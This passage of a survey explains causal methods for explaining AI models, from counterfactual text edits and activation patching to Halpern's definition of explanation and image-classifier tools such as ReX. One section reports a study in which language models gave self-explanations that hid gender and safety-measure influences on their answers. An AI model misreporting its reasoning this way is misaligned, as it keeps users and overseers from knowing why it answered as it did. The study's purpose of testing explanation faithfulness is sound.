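The comparison favours the baseline because it uses information about what the edit is supposed to change, and TCAV does not. TCAV's score for "service" is the same whether the edit makes the waiter friendly or removes the waiter from the review, so part of its poor result comes from measuring something different. That is still a good reason not to read a TCAV score as the effect of a particular change.

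### Counterfactuals written by language models

Hiring people to edit reviews is slow and expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model edit the reviews instead. Using a causal graph, they prompted the model to hold confounders fixed, and their prompts can also list concepts that the change may affect in turn. On CEBaB, these edits gave much better estimates than any method that searches for a similar existing review.

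Gat and colleagues also prove that an explanation based on suitable counterfactuals ranks concepts in the order of their true effects, while methods that use only observed data can get the order wrong. The proof assumes that the counterfactuals produce the right output on average. It does not show that a language model can write such counterfactuals, and with CEBaB, researchers can only compare the model's counterfactuals with edits by people.

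Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark in which the correct counterfactual comes from known equations. Each pair of texts arises in four steps:

1. A structural causal model generates values for at least eight concepts. In the data on job applicants, for example, gender affects education and work experience, and these affect the applicant's quality.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from those values, a persona and a template taken from real writing.
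3. The researchers change one concept and recompute the concepts it affects, with the same noise.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values, with the same persona and template.

The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses about their risk of workplace violence and forum posts about symptoms. The ranking of methods reversed. These are average errors, where lower is better:

| Method | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
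|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Existing text with the same predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Best method that searches existing texts | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The explained models differ between the benchmarks, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a column. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate how people edit short reviews, whereas LIBERTy gives higher scores to texts that match the process that generated its data. This seems plausible, but that process includes GPT-4o's writing habits, so a language model that made a clean edit could score lower because GPT-4o would have phrased the new text differently.

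The best search method on LIBERTy finds similar texts using a network trained to predict the outcome. Gat and colleagues tested a similar method on CEBaB, and it did no better than picking a review at random when each method could use only one existing review. A method's rank on one benchmark is thus weak evidence that it will work on another.

LIBERTy can also measure how much a model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o is much less sensitive to demographic concepts than models trained on the data, probably because of its safety training. The results for job applicants fit that, but in the workplace-violence data GPT-4o responded to race more than the other four models did (0.72 against 0.22 to 0.69), so its low sensitivity evidently depends on the task.

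### Separating a concept from its wording

An edit to a concept also changes words, and language models can be sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a model changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The 14.9% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of gender bias.

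They recommend comparing every concept edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. For question i, the difference of interest is

$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

where p is the original prompt, p′ has the concept edit, p″ is the paraphrase, and d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. A concept has an effect beyond wording if Δ is positive on average. When Yang and colleagues applied such tests to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, only 5 of 120 were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

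A small Δ does not prove that gender is irrelevant. Gender swaps and paraphrases could change equally many answers, even though the swaps may push answers all the same way while paraphrases push them in random directions. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the direction of the changes. They found a clear gender bias on a task where a model guesses people's occupations from their biographies.

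In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example that is also convincing because of the direction of the effect. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time and gave reasons such as skills and age. When they swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

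Matton and colleagues turned this into a general test of a language model's explanations of its own answers. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and edits them one at a time. The researchers then measure the correlation between each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it. In a social-bias task, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, they misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. The test provides an independent record of what changed the output, which self-explanations lack, but it would be stronger with a paraphrase control.

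### Concept guesses from saliency maps

All of these tests require someone to name a concept first. In *CHIME*, Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) get the names from crowdworkers. They trained image classifiers on images of kitchen utensils with planted biases, such as a yellow background for teaspoons, and showed the workers the parts of each image that a saliency method had highlighted. The workers named the objects, colours and shapes they saw. Across this collection and a second one with insects, 58 people made 565 annotations of 275 images.

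The annotations then go into a causal graph. One version uses a fixed template in which an object affects the predicted label both directly and through its colour and shape. Linear regression estimates the effect of each concept, with the graph determining which other concepts to adjust for. When the researchers planted colour biases, the strongest concepts included the planted yellow for teaspoons and the planted black and bronze for dinner cutlery. For fish slices, the five strongest concepts did not include the planted green background but did include blue, a background the researchers had added to a few images as noise.

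To test whether the concepts predicted the classifier's behaviour, Biswas and colleagues found new images of the five strongest concepts for each class. The classifier ranked the expected class first for 34–41% of these images and in its top two for 68–74%. If it was ranking only three classes, random guessing would have scored 33% and 67%.

CHIME calls its regression estimates interventions, although it produces them without editing any images. The estimates are causal only if the causal graph is correct and the workers have named every relevant concept. The list of concepts is still useful as a source of hypotheses about what affects the classifier. For example, a developer could test whether the yellow background matters in the photographs of teaspoons by replacing it and running the classifier again. This test wouldn't rely on the graph.

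### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers can also intervene on the numbers inside a network. In activation patching, they:

1. run the network on one input, called the source, and save the activation of some component
2. run it on another input, called the base, but overwrite that component with the saved activation
3. compare the new output with the ordinary output for the base.

If the output moves towards the source's output, the component carries information that affects the output. An interchange intervention is a patch for which the researcher first states what the component is supposed to represent and works out what the output should be after the swap.

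Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that a unit h holds a + b and that a later layer adds c. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source (4, 5, 9), with output 18. Copying h from the source into the base should give these outputs:

| Hypothesis about h | Value from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| It holds a + b | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| It holds b + c | 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
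| It holds a | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |

An output of 12 supports the first hypothesis and rules out the other two. An output of 6 suggests that the network doesn't use h for this input. One pair isn't enough, however. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the first two hypotheses both predict 12.

The general condition is that the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

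$$N\bigl(x;\,h\leftarrow h(x')\bigr)=A\bigl(x;\,s\leftarrow s(x')\bigr)$$

N is the network, A is the algorithm, x is the base and x′ is the source. The algorithm's variable s (here a + b) corresponds to h. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that meet the condition. If the algorithm matches the network under every intervention it allows, it is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that behaves the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for research on networks' internal mechanisms, partly to prevent plausible explanations unrelated to those mechanisms.

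A network may spread its representation of a + b across many units. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning a map from the activations to new coordinates. Researchers swap values in the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible.

### Attribution graphs

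An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis to test, and an attribution graph can suggest one. It is a diagram of how a language model produced one particular output, with arrows for the contributions that internal features make to each other. Anthropic published a version of the method in 2025. Its researchers train a replacement for parts of the model, with units like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms for anything the replacement gets wrong. The direct contribution of feature s to feature t is then a simple product:

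$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w is the sum of the weights of the direct paths from s to t. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 0.8.

These arrows describe the replacement model, so researchers have to check them in the original model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have changed the answer.

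A successful swap supports only the arrows in the diagram that it tests. The diagram also doesn't explain why the model drew information from some words and not others, because the attention patterns are held fixed. That selection may be the most important step in an answer.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the same kind of check to attribution scores. The method learns one edit per token, so that the edits together reproduce a change in a language model's behaviour, and scores each edit with integrated gradients. It then removes the edits one at a time and compares the effect of each removal with that edit's score.

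### Backup components and unnatural activations

Removing one component at a time can miss components that do the same job. Suppose the adding network has two units, h and k, which both hold a + b, and that its output is max(h, k) + c. Setting h to zero changes nothing, because k still holds a + b. Copying h from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Copying h from (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 9) should give 3 + 9 = 12, but k still holds 9, so the output stays at 18. Copying both units gives 12 in both directions.

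Real networks contain such backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences with the right person's name. When they disabled the components that normally copy the name, other components that had contributed little did much of the copying instead. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

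Interventions on inputs or activations can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, as Abraham and colleagues warn. Setting a unit to zero, or pushing it far beyond its usual range, is especially risky. Copying a value from a real input is safer, but that value may still form a new combination with the network's other values. In both inputs to the adding network, c happens to equal a + b. If that were true of all its training data, the swap would combine a sum of 9 with a c of 3, which never occurred in training. Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness when they pair a heavy patient's weight with a slim patient's waist.

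Such a swap may still be informative. If the output were 18 instead of 12, the network might be doubling a + b and ignoring c, a shortcut that would have worked on all its training data. But the unfamiliar state created by the swap could also have caused the unexpected output. Trying several source inputs, and favouring those that create familiar combinations, can help distinguish these explanations.

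### When several explanations pass the test

A hypothesis can pass every interchange test even if the network works differently. For example, a layer of the adding network might have the units p = a + b + c and q = a + b − c, with p as the output. The network has then already computed the total at this layer and doesn't use q. The new coordinates u = (p + q)/2 and v = (p − q)/2 equal a + b and c. Copying u from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives u = 9 and v = 3. Converting back gives p = u + v = 12, so the output is 12.

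The swap works for every pair of inputs because it takes information from the unused unit q and writes it into p. This makes the output appear to depend on a stored value of a + b. Changing q alone would have exposed the problem, since the output would have stayed the same. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier warnings about "interpretability illusions" in this kind of research, along with replies that dispute some of them.

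More flexible maps make the problem much worse. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof mainly requires that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, some state of the layer produces it. The map can then identify the inputs involved, run the algorithm to get its answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer, whether or not the network itself implements the algorithm.

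The proof doesn't show that researchers would find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. One task was to read a sentence about two people and predict which of them receives something. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched a proposed algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had been fully trained.

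The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, which suggests they had partly memorised the names instead of finding a general mechanism. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, and so is repeating the analysis on a random network. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but the example with p and q shows that a linear map can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but say they cannot formally justify that intuition.

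Even without a flexible map, a network may have no single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

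Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, and both passed the interchange test perfectly, each in several places. They also found many circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, that made no errors, and single circuits had several consistent interpretations. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to distinguish hypotheses, and a richer task might rule out more of them. But nobody can check every explanation of a large network, and finding one that works doesn't show that it is the only one.

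How much this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict or control what the network does. A developer who wants to stop a model from using a watermark can accept any circuit that makes this possible, provided the change also works on new images. An auditor who wants to certify that a model never considers race can't rely on one good explanation that leaves race out, because an equally good one might include it.

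### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Editing an input shows how the model responds to that change on inputs like those tested. Patching an internal value shows that the value can affect the output in the states tested. Both methods give causal findings about the model only.

LIBERTy's symptom data show that a concept's effect on a model's predictions can differ greatly from its effect in the world. In its equations, the disease causes the symptoms, so a headache has no effect on the disease. But when the researchers changed whether a forum post described a headache, the predictions of all five models shifted, with average sensitivity scores between 0.36 and 0.53. The models have good reason to use headaches in their predictions, since a symptom is evidence about the disease that causes it.

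Toker and colleagues know this because they wrote the equations, which also let them compare a model's responses with the true effects in the workplace-violence data. A small language model trained on the data had a sensitivity of 1.31 to gender, close to the true value of 1.27, but its sensitivity to race was 0.69 when the true value was 0.48. For real nurses or patients, the true effects have to come from evidence about the people themselves, because experiments on the model show only how the model responds.

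## A definition of explanation that depends on both causes and the audience's knowledge

Editing an input or patching an internal value can show what caused an output, but not which of the causes a particular person needs to hear about. In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of explanation that covers both, which Halpern revised in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the revised version to AI. Roughly, an explanation is a minimal set of facts that includes at least part of an actual cause and would be enough for the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible.

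### Actual causes

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event. The obvious test, changing the suspected cause to see whether the event still happens, can miss an actual cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives an example in which a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her. If her credit were good, the bank would still reject her for being a woman. Neither change alters the outcome, so the test identifies neither her gender nor her credit as a cause.

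Halpern's definition solves this by holding some other variables at their actual values. Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change only her gender, she gets the loan. Changing her credit wouldn't get her the loan, whatever we held fixed, so her gender is an actual cause and her credit isn't.

In symbols, M is the causal model and u is a context, which fixes everything the model takes from outside. The facts X = x are an actual cause of the outcome φ in u if:

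1. X = x and φ both hold in u.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that

$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.

The square brackets contain an intervention, and the formula means that φ would not have happened under that intervention. W can be empty, in which case the formula is the obvious test.

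### What the listener considers possible

The listener's knowledge is represented by K, the set of contexts the listener considered possible before learning of the outcome. The facts X = x explain φ relative to K if they meet four conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** Setting X to x produces φ in every context in K, or (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for all u in K.
- **Causal relevance.** In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one of the facts in X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ, perhaps together with other facts.
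- **Minimality.** No smaller part of X = x is both sufficient and causally relevant.
- **Possibility.** X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

Halpern also defines a sufficient cause, which doesn't depend on a listener. It must hold in the actual context and include part of an actual cause there. It must also be enough to bring about the outcome in every context the model allows, and contain no redundant facts.

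Chockler and Halpern illustrate these ideas with an example of three arsonists in a dry forest. The first three contexts below are theirs, and the fourth is added to show the effect of K more clearly.

| Context | Matches needed | Who drops one | Fire if arsonist 1 is set to drop one | Fire if arsonists 1 and 2 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | One | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| u2 | One | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
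| u3 | Two | 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| u4 | Two | Nobody | No | Yes |

Suppose the listener knows that one match is enough, so that K = {u1, u2}. Then "arsonist 1 dropped a match" explains the fire, because that match would be enough in both contexts and is part of an actual cause in both. In u1, the forest survives only if neither arsonist 1 nor arsonist 2 drops a match, so their two matches together are the actual cause. In u2, all three matches together are the actual cause.

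Adding u3 to K doesn't change the explanation. The forest needs two matches in u3, but arsonist 3 supplies the second. Once u4 is added, the explanation has to mention both arsonists 1 and 2, because arsonist 1's match alone would not start a fire in u4.

Greater knowledge can shorten an explanation, because each context the listener rules out is one fewer case the explanation has to cover. If an explanation still holds in at least one context in the smaller set K, then all or part of it is an explanation for that K. A shortened explanation must still include part of an actual cause, whereas the compatibility term that Jeyasothy and colleagues add to a search only measures how well an explanation fits the user's knowledge.

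Requiring causal relevance rules out some silly explanations, such as "it was Tuesday." This explanation is technically sufficient when K = {u1, u2}, because the forest burns in both u1 and u2 whatever day it is, but the day isn't part of any actual cause.

An explanation can meet the definition without telling the listener anything new. Arsonist 1 drops a match in both u1 and u2, so this listener already knew about the match. Halpern's book calls such an explanation trivial. It can still be useful to learn which of several known facts was enough.

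### A full or partial explanation for the clinic

The clinic's program flags a patient when 0.4·weight + 0.6·glucose exceeds 0.5, and the flagged patient has a value of 1 for each. With glucose at 1, the program flags anyone whose weight is above −0.25, which includes everyone of above-average weight. So "glucose is 1" fully explains the flag to a doctor who treats only patients of above-average weight, but a doctor who treats patients of every weight also needs to know the patient's weight.

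The second doctor may still prefer a short answer. Halpern allows partial explanations and assigns each one two probabilities, α and β. β is the probability that setting the facts produces the outcome. In contexts where the facts and the outcome both hold, α is the probability that the facts include part of an actual cause. If weight is normally distributed, "glucose is 1" has a β of about 0.60. Its α is almost 1, because a low enough glucose value would remove nearly any flag.

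### Why this rather than that

Two people with the same knowledge may still want different explanations. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question depends on a set of alternatives, which the wording often leaves out. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate an apple rather than another fruit. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed social science research on explanation in 2019 and concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

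Suppose the flagged patient asks, "Why me and not my neighbour?" A neighbour with the same weight but average glucose has a score of 0.4, so the answer is glucose. A neighbour with the same glucose but a weight of −0.5 also scores 0.4, but then the answer is weight, even though the patient, the program and the flag are the same.

The definition of an actual cause requires only a change that prevents φ, while answering a contrastive question requires a change that produces a particular alternative. For a flag, the two requirements are the same, because the only alternative is no flag. But someone who asks why a classifier chose "husky" rather than "wolf" won't learn much from a change that produces "cat". Buçinca and colleagues used this kind of contrast to compare the AI's recommendation with the reader's likely mistake.

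### Approximating explanations of images

For an image classifier, Chockler and Halpern treat the pixels as variables that jointly cause the label, and assume that pixels don't affect one another. A context is an image, and K is a set of images. They prove that if K contains every possible image and some image gets a different label, any minimal sufficient set of pixels is also causally relevant.

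An image can have several explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. An earlier version of the definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, required part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself. Chockler and Halpern object to this using the example of an election in which three people can vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Any single vote should explain the win, but under the earlier version, only an explanation that cites all three votes qualifies.

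Exact computation is impractical for real images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2^50,176 sets to check. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that the problem is intractable in general and offer an approximation called ReX. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. A masked rectangle has a fixed value, usually zero.
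3. Give each rectangle a responsibility score.
4. Divide the rectangles that have high scores again, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
5. Repeat with other random divisions and average the scores.
6. Start from a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of their scores until the classifier returns the original label. The visible pixels are the explanation.

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, instead of doubling with each one.

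In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a rectangle that is enough by itself has a responsibility score of 1, and a rectangle in a smallest sufficient set of five scores 1/5. The usual definition, given in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026), is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before this one makes a difference. If a candidate needs one vote and gets three, ReX's definition gives each vote 1, while the usual definition gives each vote 1/3. If the candidate needs all three votes, the results are reversed. Chockler and colleagues define responsibility by the size of the sufficient set, but their published pseudocode uses the 1/(1 + k) formula, so anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should check the software.

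ReX's explanations covered an average of 3–5% of the image, less than those of the other black-box tools. In one photo of a partly hidden bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". ReX also did best on insertion curves, which measure how quickly the classifier becomes confident as the top-ranked pixels appear. Both measures reward finding a few pixels that are enough for the label, which is what ReX is designed to do, but they don't test whether people understand the result. On brain scans, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs*, found that ReX did better than other black-box tools and about as well as Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, though all the tools had limitations.

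ReX also leaves out the audience, because its K is always the original image and its partly masked versions, whoever the reader is. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked image falls outside the distribution of ordinary images, and *3D ReX* (2025) notes that the right way to mask is open to debate. A tyre on a black background may be enough for the network to output "bus", even if the network relies mainly on other features in ordinary photographs.

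The tyre may also be unnecessary, since the rest of the bus could be enough for the label. Kelly and Chockler therefore divide an image into sufficient and necessary parts in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025). A complete explanation contains pixels that are enough for the label and whose removal changes it. They found that the patterns of sufficient and necessary pixels differ between models.

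### Explaining "no tumour"

Masking works badly when a classifier's output is that something, such as a brain tumour, is absent. A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious pixel to start with. Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition still applies if K is chosen carefully.

If K contains scans of the general population, almost any single pixel looks like a good explanation for the label "no tumour", even though one pixel is not a sensible reason to rule out a tumour. Tumours are rare, so most scans with that pixel value get the label "no tumour", which makes β high. α is high too, because changing the pixel along with enough others would produce "tumour".

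They suggest using scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely sites. For an expert, K could instead cover only the most suspicious regions, much as one radiologist might show another why a worrying spot is harmless. If the smallest possible tumour size is known, a grid of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also be enough. This works because tumours are bright on these scans. A similar grid couldn't explain why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

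*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents nito, a tool that implements a version of this idea. It prepares a template from the model and the dataset in advance, then projects it onto each new scan.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead answer the contrastive question of what would have made the classifier report a tumour. Their method takes a healthy-looking image, finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased, and uses ReX to extract the pixels that explain the diseased label. It then moves pixel values in a small area of the healthy-looking image towards those of the extracted pixels until the label changes. The rest of the image stays the same, apart from optional smoothing.

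With complete explanations as the source, the method changed the label within a fairly strict distance limit for 85% of 560 brain images and 67% of 277 skin images. At looser limits on the skin images, two image generators succeeded more often, but they also changed the images much more. An edited scan may not look like any real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and a harmless-looking edit that changes the label to "tumour" exposes a weakness. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

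### Inputs that affect one another

Chockler and Halpern admit that pixels are not really independent, since a cat's ear usually has an eye below it. Chockler and colleagues defend the independence assumption on the grounds that covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Both are right, because the pixel values that enter the classifier can be changed separately even though the features of a cat usually appear together.

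Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute actual causes when inputs affect one another. In their example, a network gives a loan applicant with high expenses and negative cash flow a risk score of 0.66, above the limit of 0.5. Lower expenses would bring the score down to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing the negative cash flow alone doesn't bring the score below the limit, because according to the supplied equations the applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, the score does fall below the limit, so negative cash flow is a separate actual cause.

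For each candidate cause, every other variable either stays at its actual value or follows its equation. With n variables, there are about 3^n combinations. To avoid checking each one, the algorithm leaves some choices open and calculates the lowest and highest scores the network could give. If the whole range is above the limit, none of those combinations removes the high-risk label, and the algorithm discards them together. If the whole range is below it, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm settles one more choice and recalculates the range.

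It found every minimal cause within three minutes in all test runs with up to 28 variables. Twenty-eight variables have about 23 trillion combinations, and checking combinations one by one worked only up to 20 variables. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags US households on food assistance to be reviewed for benefit errors. When they ignored the links between inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to the causal model.

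The method handles only yes-or-no variables. Even the correct list has 23 actual causes, far too many for most people. To turn the list into an explanation, someone still has to choose among them based on what the household knows and wants to find out.

### Scoring causes by sampling

Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* introduces, replaces the search for actual causes with an average. Like the counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues, it scores the causes of one event. Each round draws random noise, a group of suspected causes, and a group of variables to hold at their actual values. PCI then runs the causal model twice with the same noise, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with other values. For a yes-or-no outcome y\*, the score of a feature is

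$$\mathrm{PCI}=P\bigl(Y^{s}=y^*,\;Y^{n}\neq y^*\bigr)$$

where Yˢ is the outcome with the actual values and Yⁿ is the outcome with the alternative values. Rounds in which the feature is not a suspect count as zero.

In a less rigid version of the example, Alice's bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and sometimes makes exceptions. If PCI never holds anything fixed, Alice's credit gets a score of 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If it sometimes holds the result of the credit check fixed, her gender gets 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Credit still gets a positive score because the bank might have checked Alice after all.

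Averaging also gives less weight to flukes. Suppose someone drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Halpern's definition counts the match as a cause, just as it would if the person had dropped it beside a pump. PCI can give the match less responsibility if the user assigns a low probability to such unusual circumstances.

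In the paper's benchmark, exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI continued to between 73 and 145 within an hour. PCI identified causes correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to the paper's summary of results, or 89 according to its introduction. Strobel and colleagues reached 28 variables, but on different problems and with different exact methods, so the results don't conflict. Sampling can also miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables stays fixed. PCI needs a complete probabilistic model that can simulate what would have happened, which is much more than a causal graph.

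### Telling the listener what to leave alone

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) offers alternative definitions for people who want to act on an explanation. In one example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so the bank grants the loan.

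Are the income and deposit enough to explain this? Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency:

| Kind | The outcome follows from X = x | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If nobody intervenes on other variables | Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 |
| Direct | Whatever values the other variables take | Savings of 45,001 |
| Strong | If nobody intervenes on a named set of variables N | The same income and deposit, with savings in N |

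Sufficiency in Halpern's definition is weak in this sense, although it only has to hold within K. An applicant who hears that this income and deposit are enough may spend 20,000 of the savings. The total then drops to 150,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a pair, (X = x, N), which tells the applicant which facts matter and which variables not to change. N always includes the outcome itself, and X = x must determine the value of every variable in N, whatever happens to the remaining variables. A good explanation has no redundant facts in X = x or redundant variables in N.

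Beckers also defines actual causes through these explanations. Roughly, an actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and some other value of that cause would not have made the explanation better. A counterfactual explanation is an action that would change an outcome that has already occurred. If no input affects another, several of these distinctions disappear, which helps explain why methods that assume independent inputs rarely mention them.

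For the clinic's patient, N would include weight and glucose. "Exercise more and the flag will disappear" is good advice only if the patient doesn't eat enough extra food to cancel the weight loss. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which few clinics come close to having.

### Choosing K and the causal model

Halpern's definition also needs a causal model, and the choice of model can change which explanation is better. Suppose the doctor wants a partial explanation that mentions only one feature. If a weight of 1 is typed into the program, it flags about 43% of patients. If patients are given that weight in reality, their glucose also rises, and the program flags about 65%. With a glucose of 1, it flags 60% either way. Glucose therefore has the higher β if the causal model contains only the program, but weight does if the model includes the patient's body.

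Someone also has to specify K. The background rules that Yu and colleagues extracted from data are one practical way to rule out impossible cases, but they describe the data rather than what a particular reader believes. Asking readers is hard too, because people can't list every situation they consider possible.

A reader's K may also be wrong. A doctor who mistakenly thinks that every patient is heavier than average will accept "glucose is 1" as a full explanation, and will then expect a flag for a patient with a glucose of 1 and a weight of −0.5, whose score is only 0.4. None of the conditions requires K to be true, so the explanation is correct relative to K but still misleads the doctor. Halpern and Pearl's work allows an explanation to include information about the causal model, which could correct some mistakes, but only if the explainer knows about them.

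Even with the right K, an explanation for an image still consists of pixels. ReX can find the pixels that are enough for the label "bus", but a person has to recognise them as a tyre. Using concepts as the variables would make the explanation easier to read. But concepts often affect one another, and Chockler and colleagues warn that assuming they are independent may give inaccurate results for concept bottleneck models. An explanation in concepts would therefore need a causal model of those concepts, like the one Toker and colleagues wrote for their artificial job applications.
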